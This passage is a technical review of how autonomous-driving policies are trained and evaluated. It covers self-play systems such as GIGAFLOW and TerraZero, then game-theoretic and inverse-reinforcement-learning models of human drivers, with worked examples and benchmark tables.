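The tuned reward also shows how fixed traffic can supply an incentive to move that the reward lacks. The reward adds up separate terms for comfort, speed and safety, so a car that never moves does well on all three. In nuPlan the policy learns to move anyway, partly because each scene starts at the human driver's speed and partly because replayed cars run into a stationary ego vehicle. In early trials in CARLA, which lacks those features, the same reward made the driving worse. Jaeger and colleagues make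 a similar criticism of Lu and colleagues, whose reward had no term for progress. In traffic that reacts, the best policy under that reward would be to stay parked. BC-SAC learned to drive because it also imitated people and because the replayed cars would have hit it if it had stopped.

Most of CaRL's remaining failures in CARLA were missed motorway exits and crashes in which a car running a red light hit it from behind. In nuPlan it collided with pedestrians who could not react and got stuck behind IDM cars that blocked the road. The team tested the policy only in towns where it had trained, and never in a real car.

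Jaeger and colleagues also compared their tuned planner, CaRL, with GIGAFLOW, a system trained by self-play. GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 in nuPlan's IDM traffic and CaRL scored 93.1, but GIGAFLOW used about a trillion samples, a thousand times as many. That ratio overstates CaRL's advantage, because self-play counts a sample for every car in the scene and GIGAFLOW's simulator is so fast that the total computing needs were similar. The difference in samples would matter a great deal, though, for a policy that learns from camera images, where each sample takes a lot of computing to produce. Jaeger and colleagues call self-play complementary to their own work and a promising route to real cars, because it can make a policy robust to varied traffic.

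## The case for training among other learning drivers

Supporters of training among other learning drivers point to merging, where whether the driver on the main road yields depends partly on what the ramp driver does, and each can influence the other until one of them goes. A replayed car cannot respond to the ego vehicle, and an IDM car reacts only once the ego vehicle is in front of it. A car driven by a copy of the ego vehicle's policy keeps learning from rewards for making progress and penalties for crashing, so two such cars can learn to negotiate by practising with each other.

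### Practice partners that improve

*Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2019) describes a merging experiment at Apple in which a policy trained among cars controlled by a hand-written model, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), overfitted to their behavior. Tang warned that the policy would become extremely aggressive if those cars always yielded.

Self-play can teach the ego vehicle the same bad habit of forcing its way in because others brake. But its copies learn the habit too, so more forced merges tend to end in crashes, and the reward for them falls.

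Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) write in *TerraZero* that most recorded miles are routine, so recordings contain little of what a policy most needs to practise. Waymo's large public dataset, for example, includes very few cyclists. Models that learn from such recordings often react to the ego vehicle only in limited ways, and their reactions get worse the longer a simulation runs. Wu and colleagues argue that self-play creates an automatic curriculum, because the traffic improves along with the policy and the interactions get harder without anyone designing them. They cite Go and the video game Dota, where this worked very well.

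Self-play makes practice harder less reliably in driving than in Go, where a stronger opponent punishes mistakes. A better driver often makes the road easier for others by braking in time when they make a mistake. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which introduced GIGAFLOW, reports that ordinary traffic, such as cars driving in an orderly line between intersections, comes to dominate the data as training progresses. So self-play provides harder practice only if better driving leads the cars into situations they could not reach before or if designers keep some of the drivers difficult, and GIGAFLOW relies on both.

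Another argument for self-play is efficiency. In a simulation with 50 cars and fixed traffic, only one car learns, although the simulator also has to compute the movements of the other 49. In self-play, all 50 drives count as experience.

### Why simultaneous learning may not settle

Two learners at the merge usually settle into a convention if they take turns and update in small steps. Where one driver's gain is the other's loss, learning may never settle. Suppose a driver wants to jump a queue and can push in early or late, while a driver in the queue wants to prevent this and can close up early or late. The queue-jumper wins a point if the two choose differently and loses one if they choose the same, and the blocker's payoffs are the reverse. Let u be the queue-jumper's probability of choosing early minus the probability of choosing late, and let v be the same quantity for the blocker.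 The queue-jumper's average payoff is −uv and the blocker's is uv. If both follow their own gradient with step size η, one update gives

$$u' = u - \eta v, \qquad v' = v + \eta u$$

and therefore

$$u'^2 + v'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(u^2+v^2)$$

The only equilibrium is u = v = 0, where both choose at random. Every update moves the two policies further from it, and they spiral outward until one of them always chooses the same time. With η = 0.1, their distance from equilibrium doubles in about 140 updates. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it.

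In this example, each driver's updates are exactly right for the opponent it currently faces, so more data or a less noisy gradient would not help. Most driving involves less conflict than queue-jumping, which may be why large self-play projects have trained as smoothly as they have, but no theorem guarantees smooth training.

### Remedies for unstable training

The most common remedy is to have one network drive every car. No driver can then fall behind the others, and what the network learns on the ramp also changes how it behaves on the main road. Sharing is also computationally efficient, since the computer can calculate every car's action in one batch. Sharing does not rule out cycling, because a network that can tell the queue-jumper from the blocker can still learn different behavior for each and keep adjusting one in response to the other.

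Sharing a network can also make the drivers too alike. If two copies at the merge cannot tell which of them is on the ramp, training settles at the mixed equilibrium, where each goes with probability 1/11 and the average payoff is zero. When both go with probability p, the average payoff is p − 11p², which is highest at p = 1/22. If both cars went half as often, they would do better and crash only a quarter as often. Training does not find this improvement because each update is computed with the other car's behavior held fixed, even though the same network controls both cars.

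A second precaution is to train on recent experience. Some algorithms store past experience and reuse it for a long time, which is efficient when the world stays the same. Among learning drivers, old experience records how the others reacted before their behavior changed. Suppose half the stored merges date from a time when 99% of drivers yielded, and half from the present, when 85% do. The stored average is 92%, which makes going look worth 0.12 when it now loses 0.65. PPO avoids most of this problem by collecting new experience for each round of updates. In GIGAFLOW, each round uses 128 steps per car, or about 38 seconds of driving, which the algorithm goes over three times and then discards.

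Wu and colleagues add a correction called V-trace, which reweights the car's past experience to account for later changes in its policy. The weights depend on how likely the car's own actions are under the new policy but do not reflect how the other cars would now respond, so the data still has to be recent.

Designers can also keep a pool of past policies and have them drive some of the traffic. In the queue-jumping example, the blocker's preference averages out to nearly zero over a full cycle, so a queue-jumper who faces a mixture of past blockers has little to exploit and less reason to swing between strategies. At the merge, the ego vehicle learns not to count on either convention if the pool contains drivers from both.

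Tang used a pool of this kind for a "zipper" merge, traced from a satellite image, where some cars have to move left while others move right over a short distance. Each episode had up to ten other cars, and each car had a random start and exit. The policy controlled steering, acceleration and turn signals. A successful merge earned 100 points and a collision lost 500, so, leaving aside the smaller rewards, an attempt was worthwhile only if it was more than 83% likely to succeed. Tang first trained a policy among IDM cars, then replaced some of those cars with the trained policy, trained again, and kept adding newer versions to the pool.

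The merge success rate rose from 63% to over 98%. The policies also learned to yield, overtake and drive defensively. They used their turn signals even though signalling slightly reduced their reward, presumably because other cars had learned to respond. This was good early evidence that driving policies can learn to negotiate through self-play, but only on one stretch of road and among cars that largely descended from the same policy.

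Another way to reduce the instability is to use a centralised critic, which sees every car's action during training. At the merge, a critic that sees only the ramp driver's action estimates that going is worth 0.45 when 95% of main-road drivers yield, and that estimate becomes wrong as soon as the rate changes. A critic that also sees the main-road driver's action learns that going is worth 1 if that driver yields and −10 otherwise, and both values remain correct whatever the rate. In longer encounters, the critic's estimates also depend on what everyone does next, so they still need updating. A centralised critic makes the estimates more stable, but the drivers can still keep adapting to each other's changing policies. GIGAFLOW trains without a centralised critic; its critic has nearly the same design as its policy and works from a single car's view.

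### GIGAFLOW's world and drivers

For several years, self-play was too slow for ordinary city driving. EMERGE lab, a research group at New York University, reports that policies in an earlier simulator called Nocturne reached their goals 80% of the time after two days of training on one GPU. Nocturne ran at about 2,000 steps per second. GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, processes about 1.2 million steps per second on eight GPUs, so it generates the same amount of experience in about five minutes.

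The simulated world is simple, with eight maps that contain 136 km of road in total. The simulator stretches, skews and mirrors these maps to make 128 variants, and runs 38,400 copies of the world in parallel, each with between one and 150 road users. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a random destination, sometimes by way of intermediate points. Merges and blocked junctions arise without scripting when enough cars try to reach their destinations at once.

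A single policy controls every road user, including pedestrians and cyclists, who are in effect very small vehicles. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy receives the nearby road layout, the traffic lights, and the positions, speeds and sizes of up to 20 other road users. It then chooses one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration. It has no memory of earlier moments.

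The drivers behave differently because their rewards differ. Each earns reward for reaching its goals and loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, harsh acceleration and driving against traffic. At the start of an episode, the simulator randomly draws most of the weights for each driver. For example, the basic penalty for a collision can be anywhere from 0 to 3, with an extra 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. The policy receives its own driver's weights as input, so one network learns both cautious and reckless styles. It does not receive other drivers' weights or destinations.

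In the merge example, hiding the weights changes what a policy learns. Suppose each driver's crash penalty is drawn uniformly from 0 to 20 instead of always being 10, and neither driver knows the other's. In equilibrium, drivers with a penalty below 4 always go and the rest always wait. One driver in five therefore goes, and at that rate a driver with a penalty of exactly 4 would break even on average by going. Crashes happen in 4% of encounters, nearly five times the rate when everyone has a penalty of 10. Training involves more crashes, but a cautious driver learns that any car it meets might not wait. After training, engineers can set the weights to cautious values so that the same network drives carefully.

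Some of the drivers are also defective. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Between these lapses they drive like everyone else, so other drivers cannot identify them in advance. The algorithm excludes their drives from the training data, so the policy learns to cope with them without learning to imitate them.

Traffic lights also have random timings, and a fifth of episodes have no lights. Red lights last at most ten seconds. This limit is there because distant rewards count for less, so a driver at a long enough red light would do better to run it, take the penalty and reach the goal sooner. With short red lights, drivers who face a substantial penalty never have a reason to learn to run them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the policy still waited at much longer lights in tests.

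### What a trillion steps of training produced

The policy learns little from most moments of driving, because they turn out as the critic predicted. GIGAFLOW discards these samples, about 80% of the total, and updates the policy on the rest. This filter more than doubled training speed and improved the final policy. In a smaller experiment without it, up to 5% of the cars failed to reach their goals in time.

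A full run covers a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion km, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million km, that comes to under $8,000.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tracked the policy's progress with a test in which an obstruction forces several highway lanes into one:

| Steps of training | What the cars do at the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Leave their lanes and crash |
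| 1 billion | Avoid collisions, but only cars on the right get through |
| 5 billion | Begin to merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | Sometimes merge from the leftmost lane |
| 100 billion | All get through without incident |

A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without lights, took the full trillion steps. These results support using a curriculum, since a car that cannot stay in its lane never reaches a merge to negotiate. They are weaker evidence about how a car would negotiate with drivers unlike itself, because the same policy drove every car in the bottleneck test.

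The benchmarks used other traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three of them "zero-shot", meaning that it had not trained on any of the benchmarks' recordings or scenarios:

| Benchmark | What controls the other cars | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Hand-written rules and scripted emergencies | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | IDM, along the centre of the lane | 93.8 | 92.2 |
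| Waymax | IDM, along recorded paths | 99.2 | 94.3 |

Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised one by multiplying progress by the share of scenes in which the car neither collided nor left the road. The collision rates also favor GIGAFLOW, which collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for the best imitation policy. The researchers attributed nearly all of GIGAFLOW's collisions on nuPlan and Waymax to the benchmarks themselves.

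It is impressive that one general policy beat all the earlier systems, because each of them was trained or hand-tuned for a single benchmark. The CARLA result is the least surprising of the three, because GIGAFLOW's training maps were distorted versions of CARLA's towns. nuPlan and Waymax use real streets the policy had never seen, and the cars there follow formulas absent from its training. A policy that could drive only among copies of itself would have done badly. But rule-based cars are a limited sample of unfamiliar drivers, and people may be harder to cope with.

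### The 17.5 years between incidents

In its most quoted result, GIGAFLOW averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give a US average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and a rate as high as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

They measured the 17.5 years in self-play, with 50 cars in each simulated world all running the same policy. The reward weights were set for safe driving, with the penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights at the top of their training ranges. The team removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements and used regular traffic lights. The policy made 15 decisions a second for each car instead of about three, and its inputs overstated the car's size by 10 cm on each side.

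This is a fair test of whether a network can drive for a long time without making a mistake of its own, and earlier simulated traffic had not come close to this result. It is nearly useless as an estimate of safety among people. If every driver at a merge follows the same convention, none of them crashes there, even if the convention would be dangerous to an outsider. Human crash figures also include encounters with drunk, distracted and impatient drivers, which this test did not include. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present the result partly as evidence that GIGAFLOW makes a reliable traffic simulator, which is the better use of it. They also note that all their work was in simulation and mostly left out the problem of perceiving the road through sensors.

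### TerraZero and OpenGigaflow

Apple did not release GIGAFLOW's code, so outsiders could not at first check how much its results depended on implementation details. In July 2026, Wu and colleagues, most of them at the simulation company Applied Intuition, published a similar system called TerraZero. It also uses PPO, one small shared network, and random reward weights, with each driver seeing only its own weights. TerraZero scored 94.2 on the nuPlan benchmark, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93.8.

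In TerraZero, Wu and colleagues combine self-play with rule-based traffic, which they use instead of a pool of past policies to stop identical copies from settling into overly symmetrical behavior. Some of these cars follow IDM in a default, assertive or cautious mode, and can switch modes partway through an episode. Others use a version of PDM-Closed, the hand-written planner. The simulator also generates parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks and pedestrians who cross the road away from crossings.

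These additions make the small lead over GIGAFLOW hard to interpret. TerraZero trained on nuPlan's maps and among IDM cars, both of which the benchmark uses, while GIGAFLOW was trained without either. Wu and colleagues also chose reward weights to suit each benchmark at test time, though without retraining. The lead over fixed traffic is small too, since the tuned version of CaRL scored 93.1 on the same scenes. In *DriveZero*'s more direct comparison, making the surrounding cars learn barely changed the average score.

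TerraZero's result is more striking on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and overtaking with oncoming traffic to nuPlan scenes. TerraZero scored 70.9 on its 80 scenes, while the best earlier planner scored 63.7 and PDM-Closed scored 42. Wu and colleagues credit the hazards generated for training, which resemble those in the test. That explanation is sensible, but it makes the result as much a success for designed scenarios as for training among other learning drivers. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the policy avoided at-fault collisions well and lost most of its points by making too little progress.

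In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether the choice of training maps mattered. They trained one policy on each of five sets of maps and tested each policy in places where it had not trained. Scores varied with the test location but hardly at all with the training maps. Policies also drove on the left where the map required it, without specific instruction.

In December 2026 a group from the car-parts supplier Valeo, the research institute KE:SAI and New York University released an open-source version of GIGAFLOW. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that it matches the benchmark performance of GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveZero. Unlike TerraZero, it was trained only on CARLA maps, so it is the closer reproduction of GIGAFLOW's central result. It runs the original training recipe on one GPU instead of eight. On eight recent GPUs it handles 10.5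 million steps per second, and at that rate GIGAFLOW's trillion steps would take a little over a day.

The team includes Eugene Vinitsky, one of GIGAFLOW's original developers, so its work is not a wholly independent check, but anyone can now run the code. Bernhard Jaeger, who led the work on CaRL, is also on the team. In its announcement, the team describes self-play as a promising way to handle the rare situations that have troubled the field for over a decade.

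All these policies receive the exact positions of other cars from the simulator. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, 2026) extends self-play to end-to-end models, which drive from sensor input. The paper reports that performance rose in proportion to the amount of self-play training.

### Pedestrians and cyclists as learners

GIGAFLOW's pedestrians move like small cars, with a minimum turning circle and a reward for keeping to a lane. In *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), also from Applied Intuition, pedestrians and cyclists learn alongside the cars but have their own bodies and rewards. Pedestrians can turn freely and stop instantly. The pedestrians' reward has no lane-keeping term and favors using pavements and crossings and waiting at the kerb, but still allows occasional jaywalking. Cyclists are encouraged to ride near the edge of the road. A car that hits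 a pedestrian loses twice as much reward as one that hits another car.

This requires some changes to the single shared network. All road users share the layers that interpret the scene, but each type has its own layers for memory, choosing actions and estimating value. The algorithm also rescales rewards separately for each type, because otherwise the most numerous type, or the one with the largest rewards, could dominate the updates. GIGAFLOW's policy has no such memory, so it cannot use another road user's past behavior to infer hidden aims.

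Chang and colleagues tested SHRED on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Each system receives about a second of a real scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The score is higher if what really happened was likely according to those simulations. The figures below come from slightly different sets of scenes, so differences of 0.001 mean nothing:

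| What controls the road users | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone stands still) | 0.501 |
| SHRED, with the same rewards and dynamics for every type | 0.604 |
| GIGAFLOW, with scripted pedestrians | 0.619 |
| SHRED | 0.631 |
| TerraZero | 0.632 |
| Best imitation model in GIGAFLOW's comparison | 0.659 |
| The recorded road users themselves | 0.722 |

The version of SHRED that treats the three types of road user separately scored 0.027 higher than the version that does not, and Chang and colleagues found that its cars also behaved more realistically. A car learns to approach a crossing differently if the pedestrians there can stop suddenly or step out. SHRED does not improve on TerraZero's overall score, which is unsurprising because TerraZero's traffic version already had separate actions and dynamics for each type.

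Stationary traffic scores 0.501, partly because stopped cars rarely collide or leave the road, and recorded behavior scores only 0.722. SHRED and TerraZero score a little over halfway between the two. That is a remarkable result for systems trained without examples of human driving, although SHRED did build in some human habits by rewarding pedestrians for using pavements and crossings.

Chang and colleagues also used SHRED to drive the ego vehicle. It scored highest among the planners they compared on InterPlan's 80 scenes, and training with all three types worked substantially better than training with cars alone. The gain was largest in scenes with concentrated interactions between road users, as supporters of traffic that learns would expect.

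## The case for modelling other drivers as people who plan

In self-play, designers choose the simulated drivers' goals by setting reward weights or drawing them at random. Other researchers, mostly from robotics and control engineering, instead estimate goals from how people drive. The ego vehicle can then predict how a person with those goals would respond to each action it might take. The simulated person must plan but doesn't need to learn. Many of these systems plan directly from the estimated goals, without reinforcement learning.

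Modelling drivers by their goals is attractive because the goals should still apply in situations that recordings do not cover. If a driver wants to keep moving and avoid a crash, a computer can calculate a sensible response even to a car that swerves across two lanes.

The usual way to estimate goals is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for reward weights that would make people's observed actions good choices. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, fitted such weights to demonstrations in a driving simulator. Their reward had terms for the driver's speed, staying on the road, staying near the centre of a lane, and keeping away from other cars.

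### Planning against the other driver's best reply

Sadigh and colleagues use the estimated reward for leader-follower planning, which they had introduced in another paper the same year. The ego vehicle is the leader. It considers a short plan u_R, a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and calculates the sequence u_H that would earn the human driver the most reward if the driver knew that plan:

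$$u_H^*(x,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,u_R,u_H)$$

Here x stands for the present positions, headings and speeds. The ego vehicle then picks the plan that turns out best for it after the reply:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x,u_R,u_H^*(x,u_R)\big)$$

A moment later it repeats the calculation from the new positions.

Since steering and acceleration vary continuously, the computer cannot try every plan. It starts with one and improves it by following the gradient:

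$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The last product, the influence term, measures how a change in the ego vehicle's plan affects that vehicle through the other driver's response. A planner that forecasts the other car's path and then steers around it leaves this term out.

Suppose the ego vehicle edges a distance r toward the next lane, and the driver there brakes by an amount h. The driver dislikes both braking and being crowded, so their reward is R_H = −h² − c(r − h)², where c is how much they care about crowding. The driver's best reply is h = cr/(1 + c). A driver with c = 4 brakes by 0.8r, while one with c = 0.25 brakes by only 0.2r. The model doesn't need a separate rule for when drivers brake, because the braking follows from their preferences.

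Leader-follower planning treats the other driver as a decision-maker, but it is still a one-agent problem. Once designers have chosen the human's reward function, R_H, the human's response is a fixed function of the situation and the ego vehicle's plan. Sadigh and colleagues write the problem as a partially observed MDP in which the driver's style is hidden. Leader-follower planning is therefore closer to fixed traffic than its name suggests, except that the modelled driver looks ahead instead of reacting by formula.

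Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, report that this kind of planning was more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle. The ego vehicle could also try to influence what a driver did, such as getting them to change lanes. At an intersection it sometimes reversed to make the other car go first, although nobody had programmed reversing as a signal.

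### Nudging to find out who is driving

The ego vehicle rarely knows what a particular driver cares about. In the example above, if the ego vehicle stays in its lane, r is 0 and neither driver has a reason to brake, so watching them reveals little. If it edges over, one driver brakes four times as hard as the other.

In their 2016 study, Sadigh and colleagues made the car do this deliberately, by rewarding it for becoming more certain:

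$$r_t = H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and b is the car's belief about the driver's type. A belief split evenly between two types has an entropy of 1 bit, and one split 85% to 15% has an entropy of 0.61 bits, so moving from the first to the second adds 0.39 to the reward. The term r_goal covers the car's ordinary aims, including avoiding collisions, and λ sets their weight.

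Eight people aged 21 to 26, all with at least two years' driving experience, tested this in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met the automated car in three situations, and it either only watched them or probed them by edging toward their lane, braking in front of them or inching into an intersection. Participants paid attention to the road in some runs and played a phone game in others. Each went through all four combinations, in varied order.

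The study measured the probability that the car assigned to the driver being attentive. Across the probing and watching runs combined, this averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing gave more accurate estimates than watching for both kinds of driver. The car also adjusted its probing when drivers were distracted, by moving back to its own lane, braking less sharply, or backing out of the intersection.

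These results support the idea that drivers' reactions reveal their type, but the study was small and the task was easy. The reported p-values are below 0.0001, but they come from many measurements of the same eight people. The car had only two types to choose between, and Sadigh and colleagues had created the distracted type by hand, by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. They measured how well the car identified drivers' types but did not show that it then drove better.

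*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) applies the same idea to a driver's desired speed. A car that only watches the driver stuck behind it will conclude that the driver wants to go no faster than the car is going. In the paper, the car instead probes the driver, then slows down in front of anyone who wants to go faster than 23 m/s so that they change lanes. This works in simulation, but real drivers may resent it. Sadigh and colleagues admit that they had not tested whether people would accept being probed, or whether probing might make a defensive driver aggressive.

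### When the follower does not follow

Leader-follower planning assumes that the human driver knows the ego vehicle's whole plan and accommodates it. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object that people can't see a plan that stretches several seconds ahead, and that they try to influence other cars as well as adapt to them.

Their simulations show how the assumption can go wrong. In a difficult merge, the ego vehicle started behind a human-driven car in the next lane. With the influence term switched on, the ego vehicle pulled across before it had finished overtaking, because it predicted that the driver would make room, and the two collided. In another run, the human driver held 24 m/s. A planner with a two-second horizon kept predicting that the driver would speed up out of its way, and had to brake abruptly.

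Fisac and colleagues' remedy is to plan at two levels. The strategic level covers five seconds in steps of half a second, using a simplified description of the two cars. At each step the human driver sees the current positions and the ego vehicle's current action, but not its future ones. The computer works backward from the end of the five seconds and finds, for every combination of positions and speeds on a grid, how much reward each driver can expect from there. The tactical level plans the next half-second of steering and acceleration with realistic physics, and adds the strategic value V_A of wherever the plan ends:

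$$\text{value of a plan}=r_0+r_1+\dots+r_M+V_A(s_M)$$

Each r is the ego vehicle's reward at one step of the plan, and s_M is the simplified description of the two cars when the plan ends.

The ego vehicle completed the difficult merge when it used the strategic value, but with tactical planning alone it overtook and never merged. In an overtaking test, it first drove up close behind the other car to press the driver to change lanes, then went around if that failed. One version reached almost 40 m/s, about 5 m/s above its target speed.

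A longer horizon alone could explain some of this. Fisac and colleagues tried to rule that out by giving the purely tactical planner two seconds instead of half a second, and it still failed to overtake. They couldn't extend it to five seconds because the calculation became too slow, so the test does not fully separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of a better model of what the human knows. All the human drivers were also simulated.

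Most people don't want an automated car to tailgate someone until they move. The ego vehicle's reward included a preference for being ahead of the human, and Fisac and colleagues reasonably say that solving a game makes a car only as aggressive as its reward. But *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observed that the switch to game-theoretic planning was making cars more aggressive in general, and proposed adding courtesy to what the planner optimizes. The same courtesy term also helped explain how people drive in recordings of real traffic.

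### Weighing another driver's reward against one's own

Psychologists already had a measure of how much people care about others' outcomes, called social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought it into driving. It is an angle φ that sets how driver 1 combines their own reward r₁ with the other driver's reward r₂:

$$g_1=\cos(\varphi_1)\,r_1+\sin(\varphi_1)\,r_2$$

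An egoistic driver has φ near 0 and counts only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, weighs both rewards equally, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, counts only the other's. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other's loss. In laboratory studies, about half of people score as prosocial and about 40% as individualistic.

Suppose letting a car in lowers the main-road driver's reward by 0.3 and raises the ramp driver's by 1. Yielding then changes the main-road driver's utility by −0.3 cos φ + sin φ, which is positive when φ is above about 17°. A prosocial driver therefore yields, unlike an egoist. A competitive driver would give up some of their own reward to keep the ramp driver out.

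The ego vehicle estimates the angle φ by predicting the other car's path for different values of φ and checking which prediction fits best. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium between the cars' plans, which avoids the follower assumption because no car leads. However, a merge can have more than one equilibrium, and the method searches for a local solution. It could settle on the ramp car going first while the human driver expects the opposite order.

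Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on Highway 101 in the United States. The errors below are mean squared errors in position, relative to a baseline in which each car treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes:

| How the method models other drivers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Players in a game, all egoistic | 0.947 |
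| Players with the best fixed orientation for each merge | 0.821 |
| Players whose orientation it re-estimates during the merge | 0.753 |

Only about 5 percentage points of the 25% reduction from top to bottom come from treating selfish drivers as players in a game. The rest comes from estimating how selfish they are. This is good evidence for modelling differences between drivers, but rather weak evidence that game theory alone improves prediction.

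In one merge, the driver on the main road leaves no gap at first and looks egoistic. A few seconds later the driver drops back and the estimate becomes prosocial. Once the other car is in, the driver closes up and looks egoistic again. A person's character doesn't change twice in one merge, so the angle seems to be partly a running description of what the driver is doing. That helps to predict the next few seconds but is less useful for predicting well in advance who will yield. Across the recordings, though, Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were consistently more competitive than the drivers around them.

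Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, put a similar weight into the automated car's own objective and tested six levels of selfishness. They had 21 people drive alongside the car in a simulated double merge, where each car had to move into the other's lane. Some settings shortened the merge for both cars, so one driver's gain was not always the other's loss.

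### Drivers who think a few steps ahead

Level-k reasoning models drivers who reason about each other, but limits that reasoning to a fixed number of steps. A level-0 driver follows simple rules and ignores what others might do. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level-0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is level-1, and so on.

Reinforcement learning fits this scheme well. As *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes* (2022) explains, researchers fill a simulated road with drivers of one level and train a policy among them, usually with a deep Q-network, the neural-network form of Q-learning. The trained policy becomes the next-level driver. Researchers then freeze that policy, use it to control the traffic, and train again. Because the traffic's policy is fixed during training, each round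 is an ordinary one-agent problem without the instability of self-play. The hierarchy can also be short, since *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) cites experiments in which people reasoned no deeper than level 3, though this may depend on the game.

The weakness appears when drivers meet levels they did not train with. Suppose that level-0 drivers always go in the merge with the earlier payoffs. Level-1 drivers then learn to give way, level-2 drivers learn to go, and level-3 drivers learn to give way again. A level-1 driver and a level-2 driver merge without trouble, but two level-1 drivers both wait. A level-2 driver crashes with another level-2 driver and, despite reasoning two steps ahead, with a level-0 driver.

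*Act to Reason* (2021) addresses this by letting a driver switch levels from moment to moment. A Q-network chooses which level's policy to follow based on what the driver observes. In simulation, this significantly reduced collisions. The model is less simple than the original, because the ego vehicle can no longer identify a driver's level once and rely on it.

Li, Kolmanovsky, Girard and colleagues have mainly used these drivers as test traffic. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016) used them to compare two control systems for automated cars and to tune the settings of a control system. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to city intersections without traffic lights and included drivers with different styles.

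### Imperfect drivers and uncertain rewards

Nobody who uses these models thinks that people calculate best replies exactly. Their standard answer is noisy rationality, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

$$P(a)\propto e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Q(a) is the reward the driver can expect from action a, and β is how reliably the driver picks the best action. Suppose yielding is worth 3 more than blocking to a driver on the main road. With β = 1 the driver yields 95% of the time, and with β = 0.3 only 71%. If merging is worthwhile only when drivers yield more than 91% of the time, the ego vehicle would merge with β = 1 and wait with β = 0.3. Fisac and colleagues found the same pattern in an overtaking test, where the ego vehicle overtook with β = 1 and stayed behind with values below 0.3. So designers can make the ego vehicle more careful by lowering β when the model predicts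 badly.

Noisy rationality handles misjudgement better than it handles inattention. If a mistake lowers the driver's reward by 10 and β is 1, the model driver makes it about once in 22,000 encounters. A driver looking at a phone may make it far more often, because someone who hasn't seen the other car isn't weighing the consequences. A β low enough to allow for this would make the model driver erratic in everything else. A separate distracted type, like the one Sadigh and colleagues used, is a better fix if designers anticipate it and the driver stays distracted for long enough.

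In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) doubt that a driver's type stays fixed, because fatigue, distraction and stress change how people drive from one moment to the next. Re-estimating the type during the encounter helps, but only once the driver has done something that gives evidence of it. In Schwarting and colleagues' simulated merge, the estimate was accurate while the two cars were competing for the same space and unreliable before and after.

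The rewards are also uncertain, because different goals can produce the same action. Suppose a driver at 30 m/s is 40 m behind a car doing 20 m/s and does not brake. At these speeds, they will collide in four seconds. In a model where people look five seconds ahead, this driver must care little about crashing. But a driver who looks only two and a half seconds ahead could care a great deal and not have foreseen the collision yet.

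*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (November 2026) addresses this by estimating both what people want and how far ahead they look, and by letting that horizon vary with the situation. One of its datasets comes from 47 people who drove a simulated car along a three-lane road, trying to overtake everyone before their fuel ran out. The candidate horizons range from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Because the game gave points for speed, the players' goals are better known than those of drivers on a real road. This makes the data better suited to testing the method than to learning how people behave in traffic.

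### More than two cars

Computation is the hardest constraint. Fisac and colleagues' more detailed grid has about 227,000 points for two cars. A third driver would add three dimensions to the grid: position along the road, position across it, and speed. At the same resolution, the grid would then have 4.3 billion points, before counting the third driver's possible actions.

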